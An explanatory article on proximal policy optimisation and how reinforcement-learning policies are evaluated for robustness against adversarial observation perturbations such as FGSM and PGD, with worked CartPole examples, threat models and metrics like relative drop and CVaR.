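# Robustness of PPO-Trained Policies to Input Perturbations

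## What are PPO, a trained policy and an observation attack?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a paper from OpenAI, introduced it as a simpler alternative to earlier methods. Training with PPO produces a policy, a neural network that turns each observation into an action or into a probability for each possible action. Researchers test a policy's robustness by altering its observations slightly and measuring how much reward the agent loses. Their terms come partly from reinforcement learning and partly from work on image classifiers, where small, well-chosen changes to a picture can produce a wrong label.

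### The parts of a control task

CartPole is a small task that many beginners use. A pole stands on a cart, attached by a free hinge, and the agent (the program that makes the decisions) has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The cart, the pole and the physics that moves them make up the environment. At every step the agent receives an observation of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It picks one of the two pushes, the simulation advances, and the agent collects a reward of 1. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps pass, according to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, which in CartPole equals the number of steps in the episode, up to a maximum of 500.

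The state is the true condition of the environment, and the observation is what the agent receives. In unmodified CartPole, both are the same four numbers. In most real tasks they differ. For example, a car has a true position, but its steering depends on a GPS reading. In their survey of attacks and defences, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat this partial view as normal for agents outside the laboratory.

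A policy can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each observation, or stochastic, with a probability for each action. PPO trains a stochastic policy and a value function, V(s), which estimates the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its current policy. The estimate usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward.

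### On-policy and off-policy learning

An on-policy algorithm learns only from data produced by the current policy. An off-policy algorithm also learns from old data, typically by storing past steps in a replay buffer and sampling from it many times. OpenAI's *Algorithms*, part of its Spinning Up teaching material, describes a trade-off between the two. On-policy methods directly optimise the policy's performance and tend to be more stable, but they need more interaction with the environment. Off-policy methods learn more from each step but can be brittle.

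PPO is on-policy. Comparisons of robustness usually set it beside some of these algorithms:

- DQN (deep Q-network), from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), is off-policy: it learns the value of each available action and takes the one with the highest value.
- A3C, from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is on-policy and trains a policy and a value function with many parallel workers that update at different times; in A2C the workers update together.
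- TRPO, from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), is on-policy and limits each update by a bound on the KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) between the old policy and the new one.
- DDPG, which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) presented in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, is off-policy and trains a deterministic policy for continuous actions, such as motor torques, together with an action-value function.
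- TD3, from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), is DDPG with two value estimates, of which it uses the lower, and less frequent policy updates.
- SAC, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) set out in *Soft Actor-Critic*, is off-policy and trains a stochastic policy to collect reward while acting as randomly as the task allows.

### How PPO updates a policy

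Plain on-policy methods take one gradient step on a batch of data and then throw the batch away, which is expensive. Taking many steps on the same batch is cheaper, but as Schulman and colleagues note, it often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. PPO is a way of taking several steps on one batch without going too far. Its training loop runs like this:

1. Several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The program records each observation, action and reward, and the probability the policy gave to the action it took.
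2. For every recorded step, the program estimates the advantage: how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted.
3. The program goes through the batch several times in small random portions, adjusting the policy's weights to raise an objective built from those advantages. It also adjusts the value function to fit the observed returns.
4. The program discards the batch, and the updated policy collects the next one.

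The advantage estimate starts from a one-step error, δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s), where R is the reward and s′ is the next state. Suppose the value function gives 50 for the present CartPole state and 45 for the state after a push to the left. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, δ = 1 + 44.55 − 50 = −4.45, so the push did worse than expected. PPO usually adds the errors of later steps with shrinking weights, because an action's consequences can take a while to appear.

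The objective compares the new policy with the one that collected the data. For each recorded action, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average over the batch of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A )

where clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) holds r between 1 − c and 1 + c, and c is the clip range. (Most papers write ε for this setting. Here ε stands only for the size of a perturbation.)

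If an action's probability has risen by half, r = 1.5. With c = 0.2 and A = +1, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. Raising the probability further would leave the objective at 1.2, so this action contributes no gradient. If A = −1 instead, the two terms are −1.5 and −1.2, and the minimum is −1.5. Here the update has made a bad action more likely, and because the minimum is the unclipped term, the gradient pushes the probability back down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to push a beneficial change too far, but keeps the gradient that corrects a harmful one. The same applies to a bad action that has already become rarer. With r = 0.5 and A = −1, the minimum is −0.8, and making the action rarer still would not improve the objective.

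Schulman and colleagues measured the effect of the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three training runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with c = 0.2, 0.76 with c = 0.1 and 0.70 with c = 0.3. Training with the same objective but no clip or penalty averaged −0.39, because on one task the resulting policy was far worse than random.

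The clip only removes the incentive to move the new policy away from the old one, and OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* guide warns that the new policy can still end up too far away. To limit this drift, OpenAI's teaching code, which takes up to 80 gradient steps on each batch, stops early when the average KL divergence between the two policies passes a threshold. The clip also compares the two policies at the same observation, so it doesn't make one policy respond similarly to neighbouring observations.

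### What an attacker may change

An observation perturbation changes what the policy receives but not the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal version. When the environment is in state s, an adversary replaces the observation with ν(s). The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. In CartPole, an attacker might report a pole angle of 1 degree when the true angle is 3 degrees, and the pole would keep falling from 3 degrees. Using a heavier pole or a weaker motor would be a different kind of test, because it changes the physics while the agent still observes the state correctly.

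Without some limit the problem is trivial, since an attacker who can report anything can make the observation useless. Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict ν(s) to a set of permitted observations around s. In practice that set is nearly always a ball whose radius is the perturbation budget, ε. Its shape depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation δ:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, max |δᵢ|. A budget of ε lets the attacker move every coordinate by up to ε at the same time.
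- The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). A budget of ε lets the attacker move one coordinate by ε, or spread smaller changes over several.

In three dimensions, the l∞ set is a cube and the l2 set is the sphere that fits inside it. The gap between them widens quickly with dimension. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked Atari agents whose input was four stacked images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Changing every number by ε gives a perturbation with an l2 length of 168ε, so they multiplied their l2 budget by 168 to make the comparison fair. An ε of 0.01 allows very different perturbations under the two norms, and a result that omits the norm is nearly impossible to interpret.

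The size of a perturbation also depends on the units of the number being changed. An ε of 0.05 is about 2% of the distance at which a CartPole episode ends, but almost a quarter of the angle at which it ends. Every episode starts with all four numbers between −0.05 and 0.05, so an attack with this ε can make any starting state look perfectly balanced.

Observation attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the policy's weights and can compute exactly how its output responds to each input. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights. One black-box method is to query the policy and observe its outputs. Another, which Huang and colleagues used, is to train a substitute policy on the same task, compute a perturbation against the substitute, and apply it to the target. This works because perturbations often transfer between networks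 trained for the same task. In their tests, the attack did less damage with a substitute trained using the target's algorithm than with the target's own weights, and less again with a substitute trained using a different algorithm. Even then, it lowered the return considerably in most games.

### Computing a perturbation from gradients

Training a network uses the gradient of a loss with respect to the weights. An attacker with white-box access can hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gives the direction in which a small change to each coordinate of the observation does the most harm.

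The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses only the sign of that gradient. It moves every coordinate by the full budget in the harmful direction:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ J)

where J is the loss and ∇ₓ J its gradient with respect to the input x. For an image classifier, J measures error against the correct label. A control task has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained policy's preferred action is the right one and chose J to grow as the policy moves away from it. For a policy with continuous actions the attacker needs some other measure, such as how far the action shifts.

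A simple policy with three inputs and two actions illustrates an observation attack. The policy computes a score as a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights (2, −3, 1), and pushes right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. On the observation (0.1, 0.05, 0.2) the score is 0.2 − 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.25, so the policy pushes right. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of ε = 0.05 lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. The observation becomes (0.05, 0.1, 0.15) and the score becomes 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.15 = −0.05, so the policy pushes left. The score has fallen by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, which is the largest drop the budget allows. Any ε above 0.25 / 6, or about 0.042, is enough to flip the action. An l2 budget of 0.05 is not enough, because it can lower the score by at most 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19.

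Random noise of the same size is far weaker. If each input moves by exactly 0.05 up or down at random, only one of the eight combinations flips the action. If each input moves by a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05, the chance of flipping the action is 1 in 288. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that, in general, zero-mean noise has no overlap on average with any direction, so its effects mostly cancel, whereas an attack lines up every small change with the weights. The attack's advantage grows with the number of inputs. If the average absolute weight stays the same, an attack with the same ε can change the score of a policy with 28,224 inputs by more than 9,000 times as much as the score of a policy with three.

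PPO policies are stochastic, so an attack's effect depends on how the agent chooses its action. If a logistic function converts the example's score into the probability of pushing right, the attack lowers that probability from about 56% to 49%. An agent that always takes the more likely action then switches to the other action, while one that samples its action is only about 7 percentage points less likely to push right at this step.

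For a linear score, FGSM is exact. A neural network is not linear, and its gradient can point in a different direction a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking several small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓ J) )

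where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted point. For an l-infinity budget, Π simply trims any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value. On the linear policy above, steps of α = 0.02 take the score from 0.25 to 0.13, then to 0.01. A third full step would reach −0.11, but the trimming stops it at −0.05, the same answer FGSM finds in one go. On a network the two can differ a lot, and attackers often run PGD from several random starting points and keep the worst result.

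How much the extra steps help depends on how linear the network is. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, which would make one step nearly sufficient. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on image classifiers and found that the network's output was markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM takes little compute and often works, but its failure is weak evidence that a policy is robust. PGD's failure is stronger evidence. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images, the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. However, they could not rule out isolated points with much higher loss, and they studied single classifications, where the attacker cares only about the loss.

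### One wrong action and one wrong label

A policy's action changes the state, and with it every later observation, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next. Wu and colleagues point to this as the main difference between attacks on policies and attacks on one-step predictions, because the harm to a policy may take many steps to show.

In CartPole, the effect of one wrong action depends on the state. If the pole is upright and nearly still, one push the wrong way doesn't reduce the return, because the policy corrects it on the next step. If the pole is leaning at 11 degrees and falling, the same mistake can end the episode. If that happens at step 60, one wrong action has reduced the return from 500 to 60. A mistake can also have an intermediate effect if it leaves the agent in a state it rarely encountered in training, where its next few actions are poor even when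 its observations are correct.

Zhang and colleagues built a toy example with three states to show how bad repeated errors can get. The best policy takes one action in the first state and the other action in the remaining two. The adversary reports the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first state when the agent is in either of the others. The policy then picks the wrong action everywhere and collects no reward, while a policy that acts at random still collects some because it ignores its observations. This adversary swaps whole states, which is a much larger change than a small ε usually allows.

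So the share of actions an attacker can flip is a poor guide to how much return the agent will lose. At each step, FGSM and PGD, as described here, search for the perturbation that most disturbs the current action, whether or not that action matters to the return. Attacks built for sequential decisions target the return directly.

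## Why are PPO agents the standard test case?

An attack's effect is the difference between a policy's return with and without perturbations, so every robustness experiment starts from a trained policy. In work on simulated control, that policy is very often standard PPO, meaning PPO trained only on unperturbed observations. A baseline has to perform its task well, be familiar to other researchers, be reproducible, and respond to attacks in the same way as the algorithms it is compared with. PPO performs well and is familiar, but it is harder to reproduce and to attack in a comparable way than its popularity suggests.

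### PPO as a baseline

A robustness test needs a competent policy, because a policy that cannot do the task has little return to lose. Zhang and colleagues trained a PPO agent on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for walking forward, and attacked its observations at every step of training. The trained agent had a return of −113 without perturbations and −114.5 under the strongest of five attacks. The attack barely lowered its return, but the agent performed far worse than their standard PPO agent, which earned about 4,620 on the same task.

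Standard PPO's performance depends on tuning. In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) built a strong PPO baseline by searching over 11 hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the clip range. For each task, they tried 600 combinations and trained four agents with each, for a total of 2,400 agents. Zhang and colleagues avoided such a search by using settings that another group had already tuned and published.

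PPO's clearest advantage is that researchers already know it well. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, based a large study on it because it was probably the most commonly used on-policy algorithm. Four years later, Tan and colleagues called it "ubiquitous". Readers who know what a PPO agent normally scores on Walker2d can tell when an author has attacked a badly trained one.

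Reproducing a PPO agent is harder, because training depends on random numbers and two runs with the same code and settings can produce quite different policies. Zhang and colleagues (2020) repeated their PPO training at least 15 times on each task to check their results. For a follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setup and reported the one with median robustness. Even so, the two papers give different results for standard PPO on Walker2d. Under an attack that looks for the observation that changes the agent's action most, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05, the average return was 4,469 in the 2020 paper and 2,869 in the 2021 paper. Different trained agents, different attack settings or both could explain the gap.

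The last requirement, comparable attacks, is hard to meet because PPO learns V(s) and not Q(s, a). One common attack uses Q to find a false observation that makes the agent take a low-value action in the true state. DDPG and SAC learn a Q function during training, which the attacker can use. Against PPO, the attacker can instead look for a false observation with a low V, but that observation may not lead to a bad action. For example, if a CartPole pole leans 3 degrees to the right, reporting 5 degrees lowers V, but the agent still pushes right, as it should.

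On Walker2d, this substitute attack lowered PPO's return only from 4,620 to 4,589. Zhang and colleagues then trained a separate action-value function for the finished policy and used it in an attack that lowered the return to 914. Their method works on both PPO and DDPG, but *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) still uses a PGD attack that minimises Q for SAC and V for PPO. A comparison that relied on this attack alone could make PPO look more robust than it is.

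### What PPO offered in 2017

Schulman and colleagues designed PPO to match the reliability of TRPO with a simpler update. TRPO enforces its KL limit by approximating its objective with a linear function and the limit with a quadratic one, then solving the result with an iterative method that needs second-derivative information. PPO needs only first derivatives, so an ordinary optimiser such as Adam can train it, and a programmer can turn a basic policy-gradient program into PPO by changing a few lines. PPO also allows the policy and the value function to share network weights, which TRPO does not.

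The 2017 paper compared PPO with several other algorithms on seven tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The others were TRPO, two versions of A2C, a plain policy-gradient method with an adaptive step size, and the cross-entropy method, which searches for good policies without gradients. After one million training steps per task, PPO did better than the others on almost all the tasks.

The results on 49 Atari games were more mixed. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with A2C and ACER, an actor-critic method that reuses old data from a replay buffer. PPO tended to learn faster, with the highest average return over the whole of training in 30 games, compared with 18 for ACER and one for A2C. ACER more often finished ahead, with the highest average return over the last 100 episodes in 28 games, compared with 19 for PPO and one for A2C, with one tie. The argument for PPO on Atari was that it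 performed about as well as ACER and was much simpler.

PPO also suits a wide range of tasks. Its update needs only the probability that the policy gives to the action taken, so the same algorithm can choose joystick moves or set motor torques. DQN, by contrast, needs a short list of actions to compare, and DDPG needs continuous actions. TRPO is as flexible as PPO in this respect, so flexibility does not explain why PPO replaced it.

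PPO is also practical because it can draw each batch from many simulators running in parallel. Andrychowicz and colleagues used 256 parallel environments in their base configuration. Running simulators in parallel can save a lot of time when training small control policies because, as Zhang and colleagues note, simulation often takes longer than updating the network.

Shared software made PPO even easier to adopt. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used open-source library, provides PPO, A2C, DQN, DDPG, TD3 and SAC through a common interface, so a researcher can train policies with all six and test them with the same attack code. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe such libraries in *RobustRLlib* as a basis for reproducible implementations and fair comparisons, and their own library uses PPO, TRPO and SAC as its standard online algorithms.

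### Borrowed tasks, budgets and code

Zhang and colleagues began their 2020 robustness analysis with PPO because a stochastic policy is the most general case. For continuous actions, PPO usually draws each action from a normal distribution, so a short formula gives the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions for a true and a perturbed observation. That made PPO convenient for designing attacks and for training against them.

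Zhang and colleagues also needed a well-tuned implementation, and took one from Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. That group had published tuned settings for Walker2d, Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues tested PPO on the same three tasks, with l-infinity budgets of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075 respectively, and released their code and trained agents. The 2021 follow-up kept the budgets for Walker2d and Hopper, dropped Humanoid, and added Ant and HalfCheetah, each with a budget of 0.15. It used PPO to train both the agents and the adversaries that attacked them.

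Later papers have reused much of this. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, which studies SAC, uses the same four tasks and budgets as the 2021 paper. In September 2026, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* still used the standard budget for each task, with the stated aim of keeping its results comparable with earlier ones. It also used PPO to train two of its three kinds of attacker.

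*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), from the same month, shows how much of an experimental setup can carry over from earlier work. Its experiments trained every method with PPO for two million steps, the same number Zhang and colleagues had used for their Hopper and Walker2d agents. The networks had two layers of 64 units, as in Schulman and colleagues' 2017 work. Keeping the algorithm and network fixed isolates the effect of each robust-training method and keeps the amount of computation manageable. Testing six methods against learned adversaries took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task, so repeating the full comparison with a second base algorithm could roughly double the computation.

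Researchers now also test PPO agents on tasks other than robot walking. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, studied teams of agents that find routes across a grid. Ahmed describes a single PPO policy shared by all the agents as the standard solution when each agent sees only its surroundings. The study used the same kind of l-infinity perturbation as Zhang and colleagues and adapted their robust-training method to pathfinding.

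Some recent work changes part of the inherited design, though PPO remains the usual choice. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (November 2026) replaces the single budget with a separate limit for each coordinate, which can vary with the state, but its experiments still test attacks on standard PPO and three robust variants on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) departs further by using a SAC agent on HalfCheetah and an l2 budget.

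Reusing earlier test setups makes results easier to compare. A researcher can compare a new score for Hopper at ε = 0.075 with scores from several earlier papers, provided the attacks are also comparable. But repeated use of a perturbation budget does not make it realistic. The right budget for a physical robot depends on its sensors' errors and its attacker's access, which experiments on Hopper cannot determine. The evidence is also concentrated on a handful of simulated bodies, while other tasks get far less attention.

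### Best score and accepted reference

PPO is the standard test case for robustness because researchers accept it as the algorithm a new method should beat. Authors sometimes call PPO "state of the art" in this sense. The phrase can also mean that PPO gets the highest score on a task, but that was already doubtful in 2017, when ACER finished ahead on more Atari games than PPO did.

After SAC appeared in 2018, it was harder to argue that PPO scored best. In continuous-control experiments that year, Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC performed about as well as PPO and other algorithms on the easier tasks, but learned faster and reached higher returns on the harder ones. Reusing old data helps SAC learn from fewer steps, though this matters less when simulation takes little compute and runs in parallel. PPO can then be the more practical choice even if it needs more steps.

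PPO's design can also be improved. Tan and colleagues scaled each complete PPO update up or down before applying it to the policy's weights. Choosing the scale improved performance by 5–10% over their heavily tuned baseline on two of three groups of tasks, but made no improvement on the third.

PPO can still serve as a baseline despite these results, because a baseline needs a known and respectable score, not necessarily the highest one. They do mean, however, that showing standard PPO is fragile does not show that the best available agent for the task is equally fragile.

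### One name for many programs

The PPO objective is short, but a working program contains many other choices. Engstrom and colleagues identified nine additions in OpenAI's standard code that the 2017 paper mentioned only briefly or not at all. Two apply to observations, rescaling each coordinate to mean zero and variance one and clipping extreme values. Two more scale and clip the rewards. The other five are a particular weight initialization, tanh activations, a learning rate that can fall during training, a cap on gradient size, and a limit on changes to the value function.

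To separate the effects of these details from those of the algorithm, the researchers trained PPO and TRPO with and without the details. They also trained a version of PPO that could use the details but did not clip the probability ratio. Each average below comes from at least 80 agents.

| Program | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO with the code details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
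| PPO without the code details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without the code details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with code details but no clip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Hopper, adding the implementation details raised PPO's return by 371 and TRPO's by 423. Switching from TRPO to PPO raised it by 47 with the details and 99 without them. On the other two tasks, the largest effect of adding the details also exceeded the largest effect of switching algorithms. On Humanoid, TRPO beat PPO by 224 when both had the details. Much of PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO therefore came from code that could be added to either algorithm.

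*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the performance of PPO without the clip as indistinguishable from that of full PPO, which is fair for Hopper and Humanoid but not for Walker2d, where the version without the clip earned 13% less and the two 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The result also seems to conflict with the 2017 finding that training without a clip or penalty failed badly. A likely explanation is the learning rate, since smaller steps can partly replace the clip. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the rate separately for the version without the clip, and the best values were about five to eight times lower than those for full PPO.

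Andrychowicz and colleagues studied the question on a larger scale, putting more than 50 design choices into one program and training over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. They grouped related choices, such as those about network structure, and varied the choices within a group at random, because the best value of one often depends on another. Some little-discussed details had large effects. Giving the policy's last layer smaller initial weights raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Rescaling observations was crucial on every task except Hopper. Limiting changes to the value function, one of the nine additions in OpenAI's code, made performance worse.

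The study also found that PPO's objective did better than the others on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. The two weakest objectives don't limit how far the policy moves, and they performed poorly with several passes over the same data. The study did not test TRPO's objective, so this does not contradict Engstrom and colleagues. Together, the two studies suggest that an on-policy algorithm needs some limit on its updates, and that PPO's clip is a good but replaceable way to provide it.

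Two PPO programs can differ even in how they handle the end of an episode. A CartPole episode, for example, can end in a fall or at the 500-step limit. After a fall, no more reward is possible, so the correct future value is 0. At the time limit, the pole may still be balanced. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an agent that could balance it forever would have a future value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. A program that treats the time limit as a fall uses 0 instead, which distorts the value estimates for earlier steps.

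These studies measured return on unperturbed observations, so they don't show which details make a policy robust. But one detail, the rescaling of observations, affects what a robustness test means. Zhang and colleagues applied their MuJoCo budgets to rescaled observations, so ε = 0.05 allows a change of about 0.05 standard deviations in each coordinate. If the speed of a joint has a standard deviation of 2 radians per second during one agent's training and 4 during another's, because the second agent moves more vigorously, the same ε allows an error of 0.1 radians per second for the first agent and 0.2 for the second.

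*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sums up the lesson of this research as "the implementation is part of the algorithm". To identify the policy under attack in a robustness test, a reader therefore needs not only the name "PPO" but also the code version, the hyperparameters, the length of training and the way the program rescales observations. The reader also needs to know whether the agent samples its actions during the test or takes the mean of its action distribution, since an attack can affect the two differently.

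### PPO in language-model training

PPO is also used to train large language models after their initial training on text. Here the policy is the language model, each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward may come from a model of human preferences or from a check that an answer is correct. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) lists PPO, GRPO and their variants as the dominant algorithms for this stage.

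GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps PPO's clip but drops the learned value function, which for a language model can be about as large as the model. It generates several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If three answers earn 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 1/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.47, so their advantages are about 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. RLOO also replaces the value function, but it compares each answer with the average of the others, which gives advantages of 1, −0.5 and −0.5.

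Some newer methods replace PPO's clip. Çağatan and colleagues, for example, use a penalty that grows smoothly as the new policy moves away from the old one. In their tests on mathematical reasoning, GRPO became unstable at around eight passes over each batch and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations. Their method stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy.

A shared training algorithm is a poor reason to expect shared weaknesses. A Hopper policy with two layers of 64 units has 11 inputs and about 5,000 weights, and it learns entirely through PPO. The reasoning models in Çağatan and colleagues' experiments had 1.5 to 7 billion weights and had learned most of their abilities before reinforcement learning began. The inputs also differ, since an attacker can shift a joint angle by 0.05 standard deviations, but a user typing a prompt can only add, remove or replace tokens, and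 there is no equally natural way to measure the size of that change. Language models may well be fragile, but the evidence has to come from attacks on language models.

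## How is a trained policy tested for robustness?

To test a trained policy for robustness, the tester keeps it fixed and looks for perturbations that lower its return. Training a policy to withstand perturbations is a different problem, although many papers tackle both. Wu and colleagues describe these as the two core tasks of adversarial machine learning research: finding the weaknesses of existing models and building models that resist attack better.

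### Evaluation and robust training

Let J(π, ν) be the expected return of policy π when adversary ν alters its observations within the budget. Evaluation takes π as given and looks for

min over ν of J(π, ν)

Robust training searches over policies as well:

max over π of [ min over ν of J(π, ν) ]

Suppose there are only two policies and two attacks. Policy A has a return of 400 under FGSM and 150 under PGD, while policy B has returns of 300 and 280. Each policy's score is its worst return, so A scores 150 and B scores 280. Robust training against both attacks would therefore yield B, while training against FGSM alone would yield A. If the tester also used only FGSM, A would score 100 points higher than B, although its worst return is 130 points lower.

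Solving each problem supports a different conclusion. An attack that lowers A's score from 500 to 150 proves that A can fail, but another policy for the same task might not. Finding B proves that the task allows a less fragile policy, at least against these two attacks, but a third attack might lower B's measured score of 280.

Testing a defence only against the attack used in its training is a very weak test. In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) note that training on perturbed inputs makes a model more robust to the type of attack that produced them but leaves it vulnerable to other types. Attackers can also study a defence and design an attack around it. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) report in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* that researchers have already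 done this to several defences that had looked good in experiments.

### A test protocol

The tester first freezes the policy by fixing the network's weights and the averages the program uses to rescale observations. If those averages keep updating, the perturbed observations will shift them, and the policy will change during the test.

The next step is to define the threat model. For CartPole, it might be that the attacker knows the policy's weights and can move each of the four rescaled observations by up to 0.05 at every step. Behzadan and Hsu define a budget by how many features the attacker can change, how many observations, and with what probability. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker a single l2 budget for the whole episode. In the video game Pong, such an attacker can save the budget while the ball is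 moving away and use it when the ball nears the paddle. The paper's attack on DQN agents perturbs an observation only when the resulting action would lower the estimated Q value by more than a set threshold.

The tester then chooses attacks and budgets. Random noise is a useful control, because it shows how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choice of direction. A budget of zero gives the natural return. For instance, *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) uses five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with 120 episodes at each.

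Suppose a test of a CartPole policy gives these average returns (the numbers are invented):

| Budget ε | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | Lowest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 480 | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| 0.01 | 478 | 455 | 450 | 450 |
| 0.025 | 475 | 390 | 360 | 360 |
| 0.05 | 470 | 310 | 240 | 240 |

The natural return is 480, and the worst-case return found at ε = 0.05 is 240. The true worst case may be lower, since a better attack could exist. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the true worst-case return can't rise as ε grows. If the measured return in the last column rises with ε by more than chance would explain, the attack at the larger budget has missed a more damaging perturbation.

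The relative drop is the lost return divided by the natural return, here (480 − 240) / 480, or 50%. It allows comparisons between tasks with different reward scales, but it can't replace the returns. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, calculated relative drops for several methods that drive a simulated car using camera images. In difficult weather and lighting, the return of one method, DrQ, fell from about 38 to 23, a drop of 40%, while that of another, SRM, fell from about 92 to 45, a drop of 51%. SRM lost a larger share of its return but still earned almost twice as much as DrQ. The formula is also misleading when the natural return is negative. A fall from −100 to −150 gives a drop of −50%, which looks like an improvement.

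The area under the return-budget curve combines the results for all budgets. Joining the points in the last column with straight lines gives an area of

0.01 × 465 + 0.015 × 405 + 0.025 × 300 = 18.225

where 465, 405 and 300 are the average heights of the three segments. A policy that kept its full return of 480 throughout would have an area of 480 × 0.05 = 24, so the normalised score is 18.225 / 24, or 0.76. A second policy that kept all 480 points up to ε = 0.025 and then collapsed to 10 at ε = 0.05 would also score 0.76. The first policy degrades steadily and the second fails suddenly, so a reader needs the curve as well as the area.

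Averages over episodes can also hide failures. Suppose the average of 240 points under PGD came from ten episodes with returns of 500, 500, 450, 300, 200, 150, 120, 90, 60 and 30. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst episodes. At the 20% level, that means the worst two, so CVaR is (60 + 30) / 2 = 45. A percentile gives the upper limit of that group instead of its average. Here, two of the ten episodes ended at 60 or below. For a robot that breaks when it falls, the CVaR of 45 may matter more than the average of 240.

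Ten episodes are too few for either figure. The returns above have a standard deviation of about 184, so their average has a standard error of about 58. With 120 episodes and the same spread, it would be about 17. Tail measures need more data, since CVaR at the 5% level would use only six of those 120 episodes. A claim about PPO in general also requires several separately trained agents, no matter how many episodes are run.

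### Misread observations and wrong actions

In an observation attack, a false observation changes the policy's action, and the changed action lowers the return. A policy can be weak at either stage, and its return under attack doesn't show which. To separate errors in perception from sensitivity to bad actions, Behzadan and Hsu bypassed the first stage by assuming an attacker that can always make the policy take any action, at any time step.

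They defined three quantities:

- Adversarial regret is the return without perturbations minus the return with them. If an agent normally earns 500 and earns 120 under attack, the regret is 380.
- Resilience is the smallest number of perturbations that causes the greatest possible regret.
- Robustness is the greatest regret that a given number of perturbations can cause. The name is confusing, because a higher value means a less robust policy.

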